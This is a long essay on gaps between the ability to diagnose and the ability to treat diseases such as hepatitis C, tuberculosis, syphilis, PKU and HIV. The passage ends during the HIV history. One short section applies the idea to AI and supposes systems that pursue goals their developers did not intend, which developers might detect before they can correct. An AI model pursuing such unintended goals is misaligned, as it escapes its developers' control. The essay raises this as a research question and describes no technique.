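# Gaps between diagnosis and treatment in medicine, how long they lasted, and what they imply for AI misalignment

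## What a gap between diagnosis and treatment is, and how to date it

A diagnostic-therapeutic gap is the time between being able to diagnose a disease, or a person's risk of it, and being able to treat it. A gap can last months or outlast the people diagnosed. Doctors could test people for HIV, or for the gene variant that causes Huntington's disease (a fatal inherited brain disorder), years before they had an effective treatment. The health-care ethicist Margaret McLean called this a "therapeutic rift" in her 1998 essay *Ethics of Genetic Testing* and expected it to widen as the Human Genome Project found more disease genes.

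Gaps arise because a test and a treatment need different knowledge. A test only has to detect something that reliably accompanies the disease, such as an antibody, a shadow on an X-ray or a stretch of DNA, while a treatment has to interfere with the process that does the damage without hurting the patient more than the disease would. In 1983, for example, researchers studying large families with Huntington's disease found a DNA marker that parents passed on together with the disease, which placed the unknown gene on chromosome 4. The marker was enough to start predicting which family members would fall ill, even though nobody yet knew what the gene was or what its protein did. *History of the methodology of disease gene identification* (Antonarakis, 2021) recounts that the gene itself took another ten years to find.

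Finding the cause of a disease does not guarantee a treatment either. By April 2021 researchers had tied 4,692 genes to single-gene disorders, and they were adding roughly one a day. Most of these discoveries did not lead directly to a treatment doctors could already supply, but Antonarakis gives an example of a gap that closed at once. A disease of the retina and heart muscle turned out to come from a faulty transporter of taurine, a simple nutrient, and patients improved when they took taurine by mouth.

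### Kinds of test, kinds of treatment

A diagnostic test explains symptoms a patient already has, while a predictive test shows that a healthy person will or may develop a disease. The likelihood depends on penetrance, the share of people with a given gene variant who develop the disease. Penetrance is close to 100 percent for the full Huntington's mutation, so a person who tests positive will almost certainly develop the disease. Variants in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 have lower penetrance. They raise a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but she may never get either.

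Infections can work the same way. A healthy person who tests positive for hepatitis C is infected but may never become ill. *Direct-Acting Antiviral Agents for Hepatitis C Virus Infection* (Dietz and Maasoumy, 2022) reports that up to 80 percent of acute infections become chronic, and that a large meta-analysis found cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) in 16 percent of people after 20 years of chronic infection.

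Tests also give some wrong results, and the choice of threshold determines how many are false alarms and how many are missed cases. Wilson and Jungner, whose 1968 report for the World Health Organization (WHO) became the standard work on screening, give an example with 100 people, 20 of them anaemic. A cut-off of 12 grams of haemoglobin per 100 ml of blood catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 10 people who are not anaemic. Lowering it to 10 grams cuts the false alarms to two but misses five cases. A test therefore becomes usable in people somewhat later than the day it first works in a laboratory, because someone has to find out how often it is wrong.

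Treatments differ at least as much. Symptomatic treatment eases symptoms without changing the course of the disease. For example, a drug can calm the involuntary movements of Huntington's disease while brain cells continue to die. Disease-modifying treatment slows, stops or reverses the disease itself. A cure lets the patient stop treatment without the disease returning. Modern HIV drugs, which people take for life, control the infection without curing it. Prevention acts before the disease begins, through vaccines, clean blood for transfusions, or surgery to remove healthy tissue in which an inherited cancer would be likely to arise. A claim that a disease "became treatable" in some year can refer to any of these, and the years may be decades apart.

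### Four dates

Four dates are enough to describe most gaps:

1. the cause date, when researchers identified the cause;
2. the test date, when a test became usable in people;
3. the partial-benefit date, when a treatment first had proven partial benefit;
4. the control date, when a treatment could control or prevent the disease in most patients.

The gap starts at the test date and has two lengths, one to partial benefit and one to control, so a single figure means little without its end point. The record also includes the cause date, which helps explain the delay but need not come first. The Huntington's marker was found before the gene, and doctors were trying a treatment for hepatitis C before anyone had seen the virus.

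### Hepatitis C in numbers

In the early 1970s many people who received blood transfusions developed a liver inflammation that the known hepatitis viruses did not explain. The Nobel Assembly's *The discovery of Hepatitis C virus* (2020) dates the recognition of a separate disease to 1975, when Harvey Alter and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health showed that neither hepatitis A nor hepatitis B was responsible. For the next fourteen years doctors diagnosed "non-A, non-B hepatitis" by ruling out other causes and checking the blood for raised liver enzymes.

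Researchers tried to treat the disease before they knew its cause. Hoofnagle, Mullen and colleagues (1986), in *Treatment of Chronic Non-A,Non-B Hepatitis with Recombinant Human Alpha Interferon*, gave ten patients interferon, an antiviral protein that the body also makes. In eight of them, liver enzyme levels fell quickly to normal or nearly so. The study does not count as proof that the treatment worked, because it had no comparison group and, as the paper noted, enzyme levels in this disease swing widely on their own. Enzyme levels were also a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure used in a trial in place of survival or symptoms, and they made the drug look more effective than it was. Once a test for the virus existed, researchers went back to the early patients and found that very few had cleared it for good, according to *Emerging therapies for the treatment of hepatitis C*.

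In April 1989, *Isolation of a cDNA clone* reported the discovery of the virus. Michael Houghton's group at the company Chiron had put genetic fragments from an infected chimpanzee's plasma into bacteria, then searched a million colonies with a patient's serum, hoping that its antibodies would recognise a piece of the virus. One colony contained such a piece, and the group soon used it to build an antibody test. By November, *Recombinant interferon alfa therapy for chronic hepatitis C* (Di Bisceglie, Martin and colleagues, 1989) had reported that 37 of the 41 patients in its trial had the antibody.

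That trial also sets the date of partial benefit, because interferon helped some patients, most of them only temporarily. It randomly assigned 21 patients to six months of interferon and 20 to placebo. Enzyme levels returned to normal in ten of the treated patients (48 percent), but only two (10 percent) still had normal levels six to twelve months after the injections stopped.

Treatment then improved slowly. *Epidemiology and Elimination of HCV-Related Liver Disease* gives the share of patients with a sustained response, meaning no detectable virus months after treatment ends, which doctors regard as a cure. Interferon alone, approved in the United States in 1991, produced a sustained response in 15 to 20 percent of patients (*The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine—2020* puts the figure at only 10 percent). Adding the drug ribavirin raised the share to 38 percent in 1998. A longer-lasting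 form of interferon, approved in 2001 and in a second version in 2002, raised it to about 55 percent, where it stayed for ten years.

Treatment was delayed partly because researchers had nothing to test drugs on. The virus infects only humans and chimpanzees, and for years nobody could get it to multiply in cultured cells. Researchers first had to work out which viral proteins to target and build artificial pieces of viral genome that would copy themselves in a dish. An early candidate, BILN-2061, lowered the amount of virus in patients, but its developers dropped it because of suspected heart damage in animals. The first two direct-acting antivirals, telaprevir and boceprevir, reached the market in 2011, "roughly 22 years after the discovery" by Dietz and Maasoumy's count. Telaprevir, added to the older drugs, cured 388 of 540 previously untreated patients (72 percent). Newer antivirals,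 introduced from 2014, made interferon unnecessary. Treatment now lasts eight or twelve weeks and, according to the Nobel Assembly, cures more than 95 percent of patients.

How long was the gap, then? The table gives the answer in years for several choices of start and end.

| Counting from | To the randomised interferon trial (1989) | To long-acting interferon with ribavirin (2001) | To the first direct-acting drugs (2011) |
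|---|---|---|---|
| 1975: doctors recognise a separate disease | 14 | 26 | 36 |
| 1989: virus cloned, antibody test in use | under 1 | 12 | 22 |
| 1997: proof that the virus alone causes the disease | −8 | 4 | 14 |

The bottom row counts the cause as identified only when Charles Rice gave chimpanzees hepatitis by injecting engineered viral RNA into their livers. By that strict standard, a proven treatment came eight years before the cause was identified. The middle row follows the rule above, which gives a gap of seven months to partial benefit and 22 years to control.

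Even the control date is debatable. A literal reading of "most patients" would put it at 2001, when the cure rate passed one half. But that rate counted only people who could take interferon, which doctors could not give to patients with failing livers or psychiatric disorders. The 2011 drugs still needed interferon, so a strict reader might prefer 2014. 2011 is a reasonable middle choice, though the date could be as much as ten years earlier or three years later.

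The control date also doesn't mean that patients have the treatment. The Nobel Assembly cites a 2017 WHO estimate that fewer than 20 percent of people with hepatitis B or C had an adequate diagnosis, and names the price of the best drugs as another obstacle. Treatment can reach patients faster where a government decides that it should. Egypt screened 50 million people in seven months, found active infection in 1.1 million and started 92 percent of them on treatment.

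### Open gaps

An open gap is one that has not yet ended, so only its minimum length is known. When McLean wrote about Huntington's disease in 1998, the gap had lasted five years counted from the discovery of the gene, or fifteen counted from the discovery of the marker, and it was still open. In 2000, an observer of hepatitis C would have counted eleven years without control of the disease, and could not have known that the gap would last twenty-two.

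Leaving open gaps out of an average makes medicine look faster than it is, because it leaves out the hard diseases. Suppose two diseases both became testable in 1990, and one got its treatment in 2000 while the other still has none in 2026. Counting only the finished gap gives an average of ten years. Including the open gap at its current length of 36 years raises the average to 23, which is still too low because that gap is still growing.

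### Whether to test before there is a treatment

Wilson and Jungner set out ten principles for deciding when to screen people who feel well for a disease. The disease should be important, have a well-understood course and have an early stage at which it can be detected. The test should be suitable and acceptable to the population. There should be an accepted treatment, facilities to deliver it and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The cost should be in proportion to other medical spending, and screening should be ongoing, not done just once.

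They thought treatment was "perhaps the most important" of these, because of the old medical rule of doing no harm. Telling people they have a condition gives them no advantage, and may hurt them, if early treatment has not been shown to improve it. For example, by one common blood-sugar threshold of the 1960s, about 13 percent of adults in England and Wales would have counted as diabetic, and nobody knew whether treating the borderline cases changed anything.

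Wilson and Jungner also worried that once doctors believe early treatment works, randomised trials come to seem unethical and the question may never be answered. They thought this had already happened with glaucoma, so they wanted trials run early. They also distinguished screening programmes from research surveys, which could go ahead without a proven treatment. However, their criterion for screening asked for an "accepted" treatment, and they allowed that doctors might accept a treatment for established disease without scientific proof of its value. A disease could therefore meet the criterion while its gap, by the dates above, was still open.

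The principles have lasted. In *Revisiting Wilson and Jungner in the genomic age*, a 2008 WHO review, Andermann, Blancquaert and colleagues examined more than 50 later lists of criteria and found that most overlapped with the original. Many of the changes to the original principles, such as attention to what a result means for relatives and what reproductive choices it may open, reflected the growth of genetic screening. Many of the wholly new criteria came from wider trends in medicine, including the move from paternalism to informed choice and the demand for evidence and cost-effectiveness. The treatment rule is under most strain in newborn screening, because sequencing can now find many conditions that nobody can treat. *Insights into National Laboratory Newborn Screening and Future Prospects* describes the question of whether to look for them as unsettled.

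A test result can be useful even when there is no treatment. McLean builds her essay around a young woman, Meghan, whose uncle has Huntington's disease. Meghan wants certainty, and she wants to plan for children. If she carries the gene, each child she conceives has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, and she could choose to have embryos tested. But a positive result would also reveal that her mother carries the gene, and her mother claims a right not to know. Most people at risk also seem to have preferred not to know. McLean reports that fewer than 15 percent took the test, even when it was free, and describes widespread fear of losing insurance or work.

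When a disease spreads from person to person, the strongest argument for testing is that it protects others. In 1990 the hepatitis C antibody test could do little for most infected donors, but it kept their blood from being given to patients. Together with the hepatitis B test, it has virtually eliminated hepatitis infection through transfusion in many parts of the world. Recipients were protected about two decades before donors had a reliable cure. Testing also helps research, because investigators can follow a disease from before symptoms appear and check that the patients in a trial have it.

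These arguments conflict with Wilson and Jungner less than they appear to. Screening means offering a test to people who did not ask for one, and whoever offers it owes them some likely benefit. Meghan asked for her test, and a blood bank tests donations chiefly to protect the recipient. The hard cases are those where an authority wants to test people for the good of others and has nothing to offer those who test positive.

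### The question about AI

Artificial intelligence could produce a similar gap. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend and would reject. If developers learn to detect misalignment well before they learn to repair it, they will have a diagnosis without a treatment. What does the history of medicine imply about how long that gap might last, and about what to do with a positive result in the meantime?

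## Tuberculosis, syphilis and phenylketonuria, 1882 to 1963

Three older gaps have closed, so their full lengths are known. Doctors could diagnose tuberculosis for 66 years before they had a drug with proven benefit. For syphilis, a useful drug arrived four years after the blood test, but a dependable cure took another 33. Phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disorder that damages the brain in early childhood, became treatable with a diet 19 years after the first test, but the diet prevented the damage only in babies diagnosed soon after birth.

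| Disease | Cause | Test | Partial benefit | Control | Years from test to partial benefit | Years from test to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1882 | 1882 | 1948 | 1955 | 66 | 73 |
| Syphilis | 1905 | 1906 | 1910 | 1943 | 4 | 37 |
| PKU | 1953 | 1934 | 1953 | 1963 | 19 | 29 |

The least certain entries are the control date for tuberculosis and the cause date for PKU.

### Tuberculosis before drugs

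In 1882, the German physician Robert Koch stained the tuberculosis bacillus so that he could see it under a microscope, grew it in animal serum and used it to give laboratory animals the disease (*Latent tuberculosis testing through the ages*). Doctors could now use the stain to test for tuberculosis by looking for the bacillus in what a patient coughed up. *Koch's Bacillus of Tubercle*, an 1883 journal note, predicted that with the cause known, the search for a treatment could begin in earnest.

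Koch announced a treatment for tuberculosis in 1890. Tuberculin was an extract of tubercle bacilli, and he claimed that it protected guinea pigs and halted the disease in animals that already had it. Within weeks patients were travelling to Berlin from all over the world, according to *Vaccine Development Against Tuberculosis Over the Last 140 Years*, while Koch kept the composition secret. He had meant to finish his research before publishing, but public excitement pushed him to publish early. The remedy did not work. By July 1891 an editorial, *Koch’s Treatment—and Other Treatments*, was declaring it dead. *The Teachings of Failure*, an 1892 address given in Bristol, blamed Koch for relying on too few observations. It also noted that many people with tuberculosis reacted to tuberculin and people without it seldom did, which made the fluid useful as a second test for the disease.

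Meanwhile, doctors prescribed rest. *Unravelling the ‘Tangled Web’* (2015), a history of tuberculosis treatment in Britain, describes how sanatoria spread from the 1890s. By the mid-1940s the main treatment was long bed rest, sometimes with a procedure to collapse the diseased lung and so rest it too. Doctors could see the cavities that tuberculosis leaves in the lung on X-rays, and they came to judge a treatment by whether the cavities closed. Health services also X-rayed large numbers of people to find early cases. *Mind the gap* traces this practice to the years before drugs, when doctors already knew that the disease began before patients felt ill.

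Hardly anyone tested whether rest or lung collapse worked. The British Medical Research Council (MRC) began in 1913 with money set aside for tuberculosis, but none of its tuberculosis committees focused mainly on testing the usual treatments, according to the James Lind Library's *The Medical Research Council and treatments for tuberculosis before streptomycin*. Many patients recovered unaided, so a doctor who prescribed almost anything would see successes. In 1945 two specialists questioned large studies in which lung collapse had not improved survival, because the results contradicted their own experience. In 1954 Scottish doctors began a randomised trial comparing bed rest with staying at work. Both groups received drugs, and the doctors found no benefit from rest.

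Deaths from tuberculosis nevertheless fell for a century before there was a drug. In England and Wales, they fell from nearly 400 per 100,000 people a year in 1838 to fewer than 50 by the 1940s, according to figures from Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine, cited in *Linking TB and the Environment*. *Tuberculosis Mortality and Living Conditions in Bern, Switzerland, 1856-1950* (Zürcher, Ballif and colleagues, 2016) reports a tenfold fall there.

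McKeown thought better food was the main reason tuberculosis deaths fell. *The rise and fall of diseases* rejects this and credits the isolation of patients, better housing and working conditions, pasteurised milk and, particularly in southern and eastern Europe, antibiotics. *Broadening the vaccine metaphor*, a 2025 paper, defends the nutrition explanation, pointing out that British deaths from respiratory tuberculosis halved between 1851 and 1891, before public health measures against the disease. In 1898, *The Crusade against Consumption* also noted that the official death rate had dropped by a third since the 1860s without any special campaign, but it credited general sanitation.

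The timing is evidence against isolation as the cause of the early decline, since sanatoria were only beginning to spread in the 1890s. But it does not show that the cause was diet rather than something else, such as housing. In Bern around 1911 to 1915, there were 550 tuberculosis deaths per 100,000 people in the poorest district and 209 in the outskirts, and mortality was higher where more people shared a room and fewer rooms got sunlight. People in dark, crowded rooms probably also ate worse, so comparing districts cannot separate the effects of housing and diet.

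Whatever its cause, the decline did little for people who were already ill. In the 1940s tuberculosis was still the leading cause of death among young adults in Europe and North America, and pulmonary tuberculosis killed about half of the people who developed it.

### Streptomycin and the drugs that followed

In 1943 Albert Schatz, working in Selman Waksman's laboratory at Rutgers University, found streptomycin in a soil microbe. It killed tubercle bacilli in the test tube and protected guinea pigs. Britain, short of dollars, bought 50 kilograms for trials. Tuberculous meningitis had killed nearly every patient, so any recovery was evidence that the drug worked, and doctors needed no comparison group. The drug's effect was harder to judge in tuberculosis of the lungs, because patients often got better without it. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that, because there was too little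 of the drug for everyone, it would be unethical not to run a proper comparison.

Crofton (2004), in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, describes the trial, which he worked on as a young doctor. The MRC chose patients aged 15 to 30 with advancing disease in both lungs, for whom lung collapse was unsuitable. Fifty-five got streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 got bed rest alone. The patients did not know they were in a trial. Each hospital had numbered envelopes containing treatment assignments based on random numbers. Staff opened the next envelope only after accepting a patient, so they could not pick promising patients for the drug. Three specialists graded the X-rays without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

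In the first six months, four patients on streptomycin died, against 15 on bed rest alone. Armitage (2009), in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, gives a ratio of death rates that implies 14 rather than 15, and calculates that chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. The advantage shrank in the next six months, with eight more deaths on streptomycin and nine on bed rest. After a year, 12 of the 55 patients on streptomycin (22 percent) and 24 of the 52 on bed rest (46 percent) had died. Streptomycin had a proven partial benefit, but it did not control the disease.

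The advantage shrank because the bacilli became resistant. *Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin* (Bignall, Clegg and colleagues, 1950) reports that resistant strains appeared in 35 of 41 patients from this trial, usually within two months. A patient's lungs already held a few bacilli that streptomycin could not kill, and their share grew as the drug killed the rest. In one series of measurements described in *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017), the resistant share rose from one bacillus in 88,750 before treatment to one in 367 after five weeks. Bignall and colleagues hoped that the resistant bacilli would die out during breaks in treatment, but in their trial with 45 patients, the breaks did not delay resistance.

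Adding a second drug to streptomycin made resistance much less common. The second drug was para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), which Jörgen Lehmann had developed at the company Ferrosan. Bacteria also became resistant to PAS when doctors gave it alone. After 120 days, streptomycin alone had led to resistance in 70 percent of cases, compared with at most 9 percent for the two drugs together. If one bacillus in 100,000 can survive any given drug, and surviving one drug does not help it survive another, then about one in 10 billion can survive two drugs and one in a million billion can survive three. A patient with severe disease carries between 100 million and 10 billion bacilli, so some will survive one drug, perhaps one will survive two, and almost certainly none will survive three. Single drugs for HIV later failed for the same reason.

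British doctors were using the pair routinely by the end of 1951, but they did not think of it as a cure. One wrote that year of patients "who would have died during 1950 but are now going to die in 1951". Isoniazid, the third drug, came into use in 1952. Two doctoral students had made the compound in 1912, but for forty years nobody recognised that it worked against tubercle bacilli, even though researchers had been able to infect laboratory animals since Koch. This history counts against the idea that the gap lasted because the chemistry was too hard.

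Doctors learned partly by accident that drugs alone could cure tuberculosis. Britain had too few surgeons and hospital beds, so patients waiting for lung operations stayed on drugs longer and longer, and by 1954 doctors were noticing that some no longer needed the operation when their turn came. By 1955 most patients at the Brompton Hospital in London were getting drugs for up to two years. Crofton, who had moved to Edinburgh, announced in 1958 that doctors could aim for 100 percent success, but for some years colleagues elsewhere did not believe his figures. The MRC's own trial of treatment length, reported in 1962, only confirmed what doctors were already doing. A fair control date is 1955, though any year from 1952, when all three drugs existed, to 1958 could be defended.

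### Syphilis

Fritz Schaudinn and Erich Hoffmann identified the bacterium that causes syphilis in 1905, and August von Wassermann's blood test followed in 1906. *Drugs That Changed Society* puts the infected share at one in six Parisians and one in ten Londoners. Doctors treated syphilis with mercury for weeks or months at a time.

The German scientist Paul Ehrlich found a better treatment by starting from a wrong theory. He had noticed that some dyes colour only certain organs or microbes, and concluded that such dyes could also attack them selectively. Atoxyl, an arsenic compound that had cured laboratory animals of the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, led him to a drug. *The development of drugs for treatment of sleeping sickness* recounts that the chemist who first made atoxyl, in 1859, got its structure wrong. Ehrlich and his chemist Alfred Bertheim worked out the right one. The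 correction mattered because, as *Chemical Structure Elucidation in the Development of Inorganic Drugs* explains, the true structure has a free amine group, where chemists could make systematic changes to the molecule.

Ehrlich's team then made variants and tested them one by one. Rabbits could catch syphilis, so the team could give an infected rabbit a compound and see whether the bacteria disappeared. *Ehrlich's "606"* (Samuels, 1911) adds that a dose large enough to kill the parasite must not poison the patient. Small, safe doses would not solve this problem, because Ehrlich had already found, nearly forty years before the streptomycin trial, that parasites often became tolerant of a drug and passed the tolerance on. Compound 606, which the laboratory had earlier set aside, passed the test in 1909 (Kerantzas and Jacobs say 1907).

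Researchers can do this kind of screening without knowing how a disease harms the body. Ehrlich did not need to know why syphilis causes sores early on and dementia decades later, because one bacterium causes both and a drug that kills it early prevents the later damage. He needed a microbe different enough from human cells that a poison could harm the microbe more than the cells, an animal to test the poison in, and a compound that already worked a little. Waksman's search through soil microbes relied on much the same conditions, except that he started without a promising compound. Hepatitis C researchers also knew which virus caused the disease, but for years they had no such easy way to test compounds.

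Doctors had tried the drug in more than 20,000 patients before it went on sale as Salvarsan, in January 1911 according to *Dioxydiamidoarsenobenzol* (1911). Nobody ran a randomised trial, but sores healed and bacteria vanished quickly in far more patients than chance could explain. Ballenger (1911), in *Salvarsan, or “606,” Ehrlich’s New Remedy for Syphilis*, saw splendid results in most patients, except in the late complications then called "parasyphilitic". Champion (1911), in *Salvarsan, or “606,” in the Treatment of Syphilis, with Report of Cases*, thought one injection equal to weeks or months of mercury. He also warned that the belief in a one-dose cure was already doing harm, because patients went home and came back with more serious disease.

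Ehrlich's success was hard to repeat. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, Salvarsan and a close relative were the only drugs against any bacterial infection for 20 years, despite exhaustive searches. Those searches failed to find a drug for tuberculosis, so the right conditions for screening made a drug possible but not likely. Salvarsan also sometimes contained toxic by-products of its manufacture. Penicillin, which closed the gap in syphilis, came from work unrelated to the disease. Alexander Fleming discovered it through its effect on quite different bacteria, and Ernst Chain and Howard Florey later learned to produce it as a stable powder. It replaced Salvarsan after John Mahoney and colleagues at the US Public Health Service used it successfully against early syphilis in 1943.

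### Phenylketonuria

In 1934 the Norwegian doctor Asbjørn Følling examined two siblings with intellectual disabilities. *The Early History of PKU* recounts that he tested their urine to reassure their mother that he had been thorough. When he added ferric chloride, the urine turned green instead of the purple he expected. The substance responsible was phenylpyruvic acid, which the body makes from phenylalanine, a building block of protein. Følling then surveyed 430 people in a nursing home and a school for disabled children and found eight more cases.

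Doctors now had a quick, cheap test but no treatment for those who tested positive. They also disagreed about whether the abnormal chemistry caused the disability. Lionel Penrose, the leading British expert, held that a single gene caused both independently. If he was right, correcting the chemistry would not help the child. An early experiment was also discouraging. Penrose and his colleague Quastel cut a patient's protein by more than half, and *Protein Substitutes in PKU* reports that the acid in the urine fell at once but was rising again within days, while the patient lost weight. The patient's body was probably breaking down its own protein, which also contains phenylalanine. In 1949 Louis Woolf and David Vulliamy disagreed with Penrose and suggested that the abnormal chemistry was poisoning the brain.

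Their theory pointed to a treatment. People with PKU cannot convert phenylalanine into another amino acid, tyrosine, so it builds up. A diet with very little phenylalanine keeps the level down. The faulty gene remains, but it does its damage through the build-up, which the diet prevents. The diet must still include some phenylalanine, because the body needs it to make protein.

In 1953 Horst Bickel and colleagues tried the diet on one child, whose development improved markedly and then regressed when the diet stopped, according to *Newborn Screening for Primary Immunodeficiency Diseases*. A single case is usually weak evidence, but the relapse made this one much stronger. It was also the best evidence until then that the chemistry caused the disability. This is the reason for dating the discovery of the cause to 1953, although anyone who thinks Følling had already found it would say 1934.

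In 1956 doctors reported two children past infancy who improved a great deal on the diet but did not fully recover. Much of the harm was permanent by the time a child was visibly disabled, so doctors had to find affected babies while they still seemed healthy. Woolf began testing newborns' urine in 1957. According to *Dr. Louis Isaac Woolf*, he and his colleagues called a year later for health visitors to test every baby, ideally at 21 days.

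Robert Guthrie's blood test made this practical on a large scale. He developed it in 1958, using bacteria whose growth showed how much phenylalanine a sample contained. From 1961, hospitals could collect the sample as a spot of blood dried on filter paper. *The Use of Whole Genome and Exome Sequencing for Newborn Screening* reports that screening began in New York in 1961 and that Massachusetts became the first state to require it in 1963. Babies diagnosed this way could develop normally.

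The control date is therefore 1963, although the principle of the treatment had not changed since 1953. Earlier diagnosis closed the gap, but too late for people who had grown up with PKU before screening. The blood test also picked up babies who had high phenylalanine but not classic PKU. Some had a different defect, in the metabolism of a helper molecule called tetrahydrobiopterin. Researchers identified this defect only in 1974, according to *Clinical, genetic, and experimental research of hyperphenylalaninemia*.

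## HIV from its identification to combination therapy, 1983 to 1996 and after

HIV became treatable much faster than tuberculosis or syphilis had. Two years after the blood test arrived, doctors had a drug that kept some patients alive longer. Nine years after that, in 1996, they had drug combinations that controlled the infection in most people who took them. Without treatment, an infected person typically developed AIDS after about ten years. Many people who tested positive in the 1980s therefore died before the combinations were available.

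US doctors first described AIDS in June 1981, in five young gay men in Los Angeles who had a rare pneumonia. In May 1983 Françoise Barré-Sinoussi, Luc Montagnier and colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris reported a new virus from a patient's lymph node. A year later Robert Gallo's group at the US National Cancer Institute published strong evidence that this kind of virus caused AIDS, and showed how to grow enough of it for a blood test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensed the first antibody test in March 1985 and the first drug, zidovudine (AZT), in March 1987. Combination therapy followed in 1996. The table gives the gap in years.

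| Counting from | To AZT (1987) | To combination therapy (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| 1981: doctors recognise the disease | 6 | 15 |
| 1983: virus isolated | 4 | 13 |
| 1984: evidence that the virus causes AIDS | 3 | 12 |
| 1985: antibody test licensed | 2 | 11 |

The bottom row follows the rule used for the other diseases, but its dates could move a little. The trial that proved AZT's benefit stopped in September 1986, six months before the drug's approval, and the largest early trial of three-drug therapy did not have results until February 1997.

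### Screening blood

The antibody test was first used to protect people who received blood. Until March 1985, blood banks could do little more than ask people at high risk not to donate. The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) later estimated that about 12,000 living Americans had caught HIV from transfusions before screening began.

A blood bank can tolerate many false positives because it only has to throw away the blood, but a false positive is much worse for the person who receives it. Suppose 400 of a million donors carry the virus, and a test detects 99 percent of infections and wrongly flags half a percent of uninfected donors. It will flag 396 infected donors and about 5,000 uninfected ones, so more than nine in ten positive results will be wrong. Laboratories therefore checked positive samples with a second, more specific test before telling anyone. The screening test also missed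 donors infected so recently that they had not yet made antibodies.

Officials also feared that people would give blood just to find out whether they had HIV, and that the test would miss some who had been infected recently. To keep them away from blood banks, the CDC paid for separate test sites, many of them anonymous.

### Whether people at risk should take the test

Many gay organisations advised their members not to take the test. It could not lead to treatment, and someone whose result leaked could lose a job, a home or health insurance. Sex between men was still a crime in about half of US states, so the prospect of a government list of people with HIV was frightening. The organisations also argued that the result made no difference to prevention, since every man at risk should use condoms whatever his status.

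Public health officials replied that people who knew they were infected would take more care to protect their partners. The evidence partly supports both sides. Gay men in San Francisco had changed their behaviour, and new infections there had fallen steeply, before a test was available. In 1999, Lance Weinhardt and colleagues pooled 27 studies and found that people who tested positive reduced unprotected sex. People who tested negative changed no more than people who had not been tested, so testing helped prevention mainly by changing the behaviour of those who tested positive.

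Compulsory testing worked poorly where HIV was rare. In 1988 Illinois began requiring HIV tests for everyone applying for a marriage licence. In the first six months the state found eight infected people among about 70,000 applicants, at a cost of about $300,000 each. Many couples married in neighbouring states instead, and Illinois repealed the law the next year.

The case for voluntary testing became much stronger in 1989, before any drug controlled the virus. Doctors had learned to prevent the pneumonia that killed many AIDS patients. They gave cheap antibiotics once a patient's count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV infects and destroys, fell to about 200 per cubic millimetre of blood. People who knew they were infected could have their count checked and start the antibiotics in time. Some of the organisations that had advised against the test now recommended it.

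### Unheated clotting factor

People with haemophilia, whose blood does not clot properly, were especially exposed to HIV because they injected a clotting factor that manufacturers concentrated from the pooled plasma of thousands of donors. One infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. About half of Americans with haemophilia caught HIV.

Heating the concentrate killed the virus. Cutter Biological, a division of the drug company Bayer, began selling a heated product in the United States in February 1984. In 2003 the *New York Times* found, from internal company documents, that Cutter had gone on selling the old, unheated product in Asia and Latin America for more than a year. It sold over 100,000 vials, worth more than $4 million. In Hong Kong and Taiwan alone, more than 100 people with haemophilia who had used Cutter's unheated product caught HIV, although nobody can say how many were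 infected after the safer version existed. According to the documents, the company wanted to use up its stock and had fixed-price contracts, and the unheated product was cheaper to make. In May 1985 an FDA official asked the manufacturers to stop selling it, but wanted the matter settled quietly.

Bayer answered that it had behaved responsibly given what people knew at the time, that some customers doubted the new product, and that some governments were slow to approve it. These reasons may explain part of the delay, but not why a company would keep making an unheated product for export after it could make a heated one.

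The French national transfusion centre also kept distributing unheated clotting factor in 1985 after its managers knew it was contaminated, and courts later sent its director to prison. In both cases the people harmed needed a safer version of a product they already used, and their suppliers could have provided it years before anyone could treat HIV.

### The first AZT trial

HIV is a retrovirus, which means it carries its genes as RNA and, once inside a cell, uses an enzyme called reverse transcriptase to copy them into DNA. The drug AZT resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, and when the enzyme adds it to a growing DNA chain, the chain cannot continue. A chemist made AZT in 1964 as a possible cancer drug, but it failed. In early 1985, scientists at the company Burroughs Wellcome and the National Cancer Institute found that it stopped HIV from multiplying in cultured cells.

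In *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS*, Fischl and colleagues (1987) randomly assigned 282 patients with AIDS or a milder related illness to AZT or placebo for 24 weeks. Nineteen of the 137 patients on placebo died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. Forty-five patients on placebo and 24 on AZT developed serious infections that healthy immune systems resist. Pink Sheet's trade report *Burroughs Wellcome's Retrovir Reduction in AIDS Opportunistic* gives the estimated chance of surviving 24 weeks as 98 percent with AZT and 78 percent without.

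The investigators stopped the trial early, when only 27 patients had completed it. They had good reason, since chance would almost never produce a difference of 19 deaths to one. But stopping early meant the trial couldn't show how long the benefit lasted, and there were already signs that it might fade. AZT raised CD4 counts at first, but in patients with AIDS the counts had fallen back to their starting level after 12 weeks. *The toxicity of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) reports serious side effects in the same trial, particularly damage to the bone marrow, which makes blood cells.

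Patients on placebo were offered AZT once the trial stopped. More than 3,000 other people began receiving it in January 1987, two months before approval, according to EBSCO's *AZT Treats People with AIDS*.

### Concorde and the trouble with CD4 counts

If AZT (zidovudine) helped people who were dying of AIDS, it might help people with no symptoms even more. *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990) reports a US trial in symptom-free people with CD4 counts below 500. The investigators stopped the trial after following participants for about a year on average, because fewer people on AZT had progressed to AIDS or serious illness. Doctors began prescribing the drug to healthy people who had tested positive.

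A larger British, Irish and French trial kept going. *Concorde* (Concorde Coordinating Committee, 1994) reports on 1,749 people with HIV and no symptoms. The investigators assigned 877 to start AZT immediately and 872 to take a placebo and start AZT only if they fell ill or, after a 1989 rule change, if their CD4 counts stayed low. They followed the participants for a median of 3.3 years, and neither participants nor doctors knew who was taking what.

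| Result | Immediate AZT | Deferred AZT |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 96 | 76 |
| AIDS or death | 176 | 171 |
| Alive after three years | 92% | 94% |
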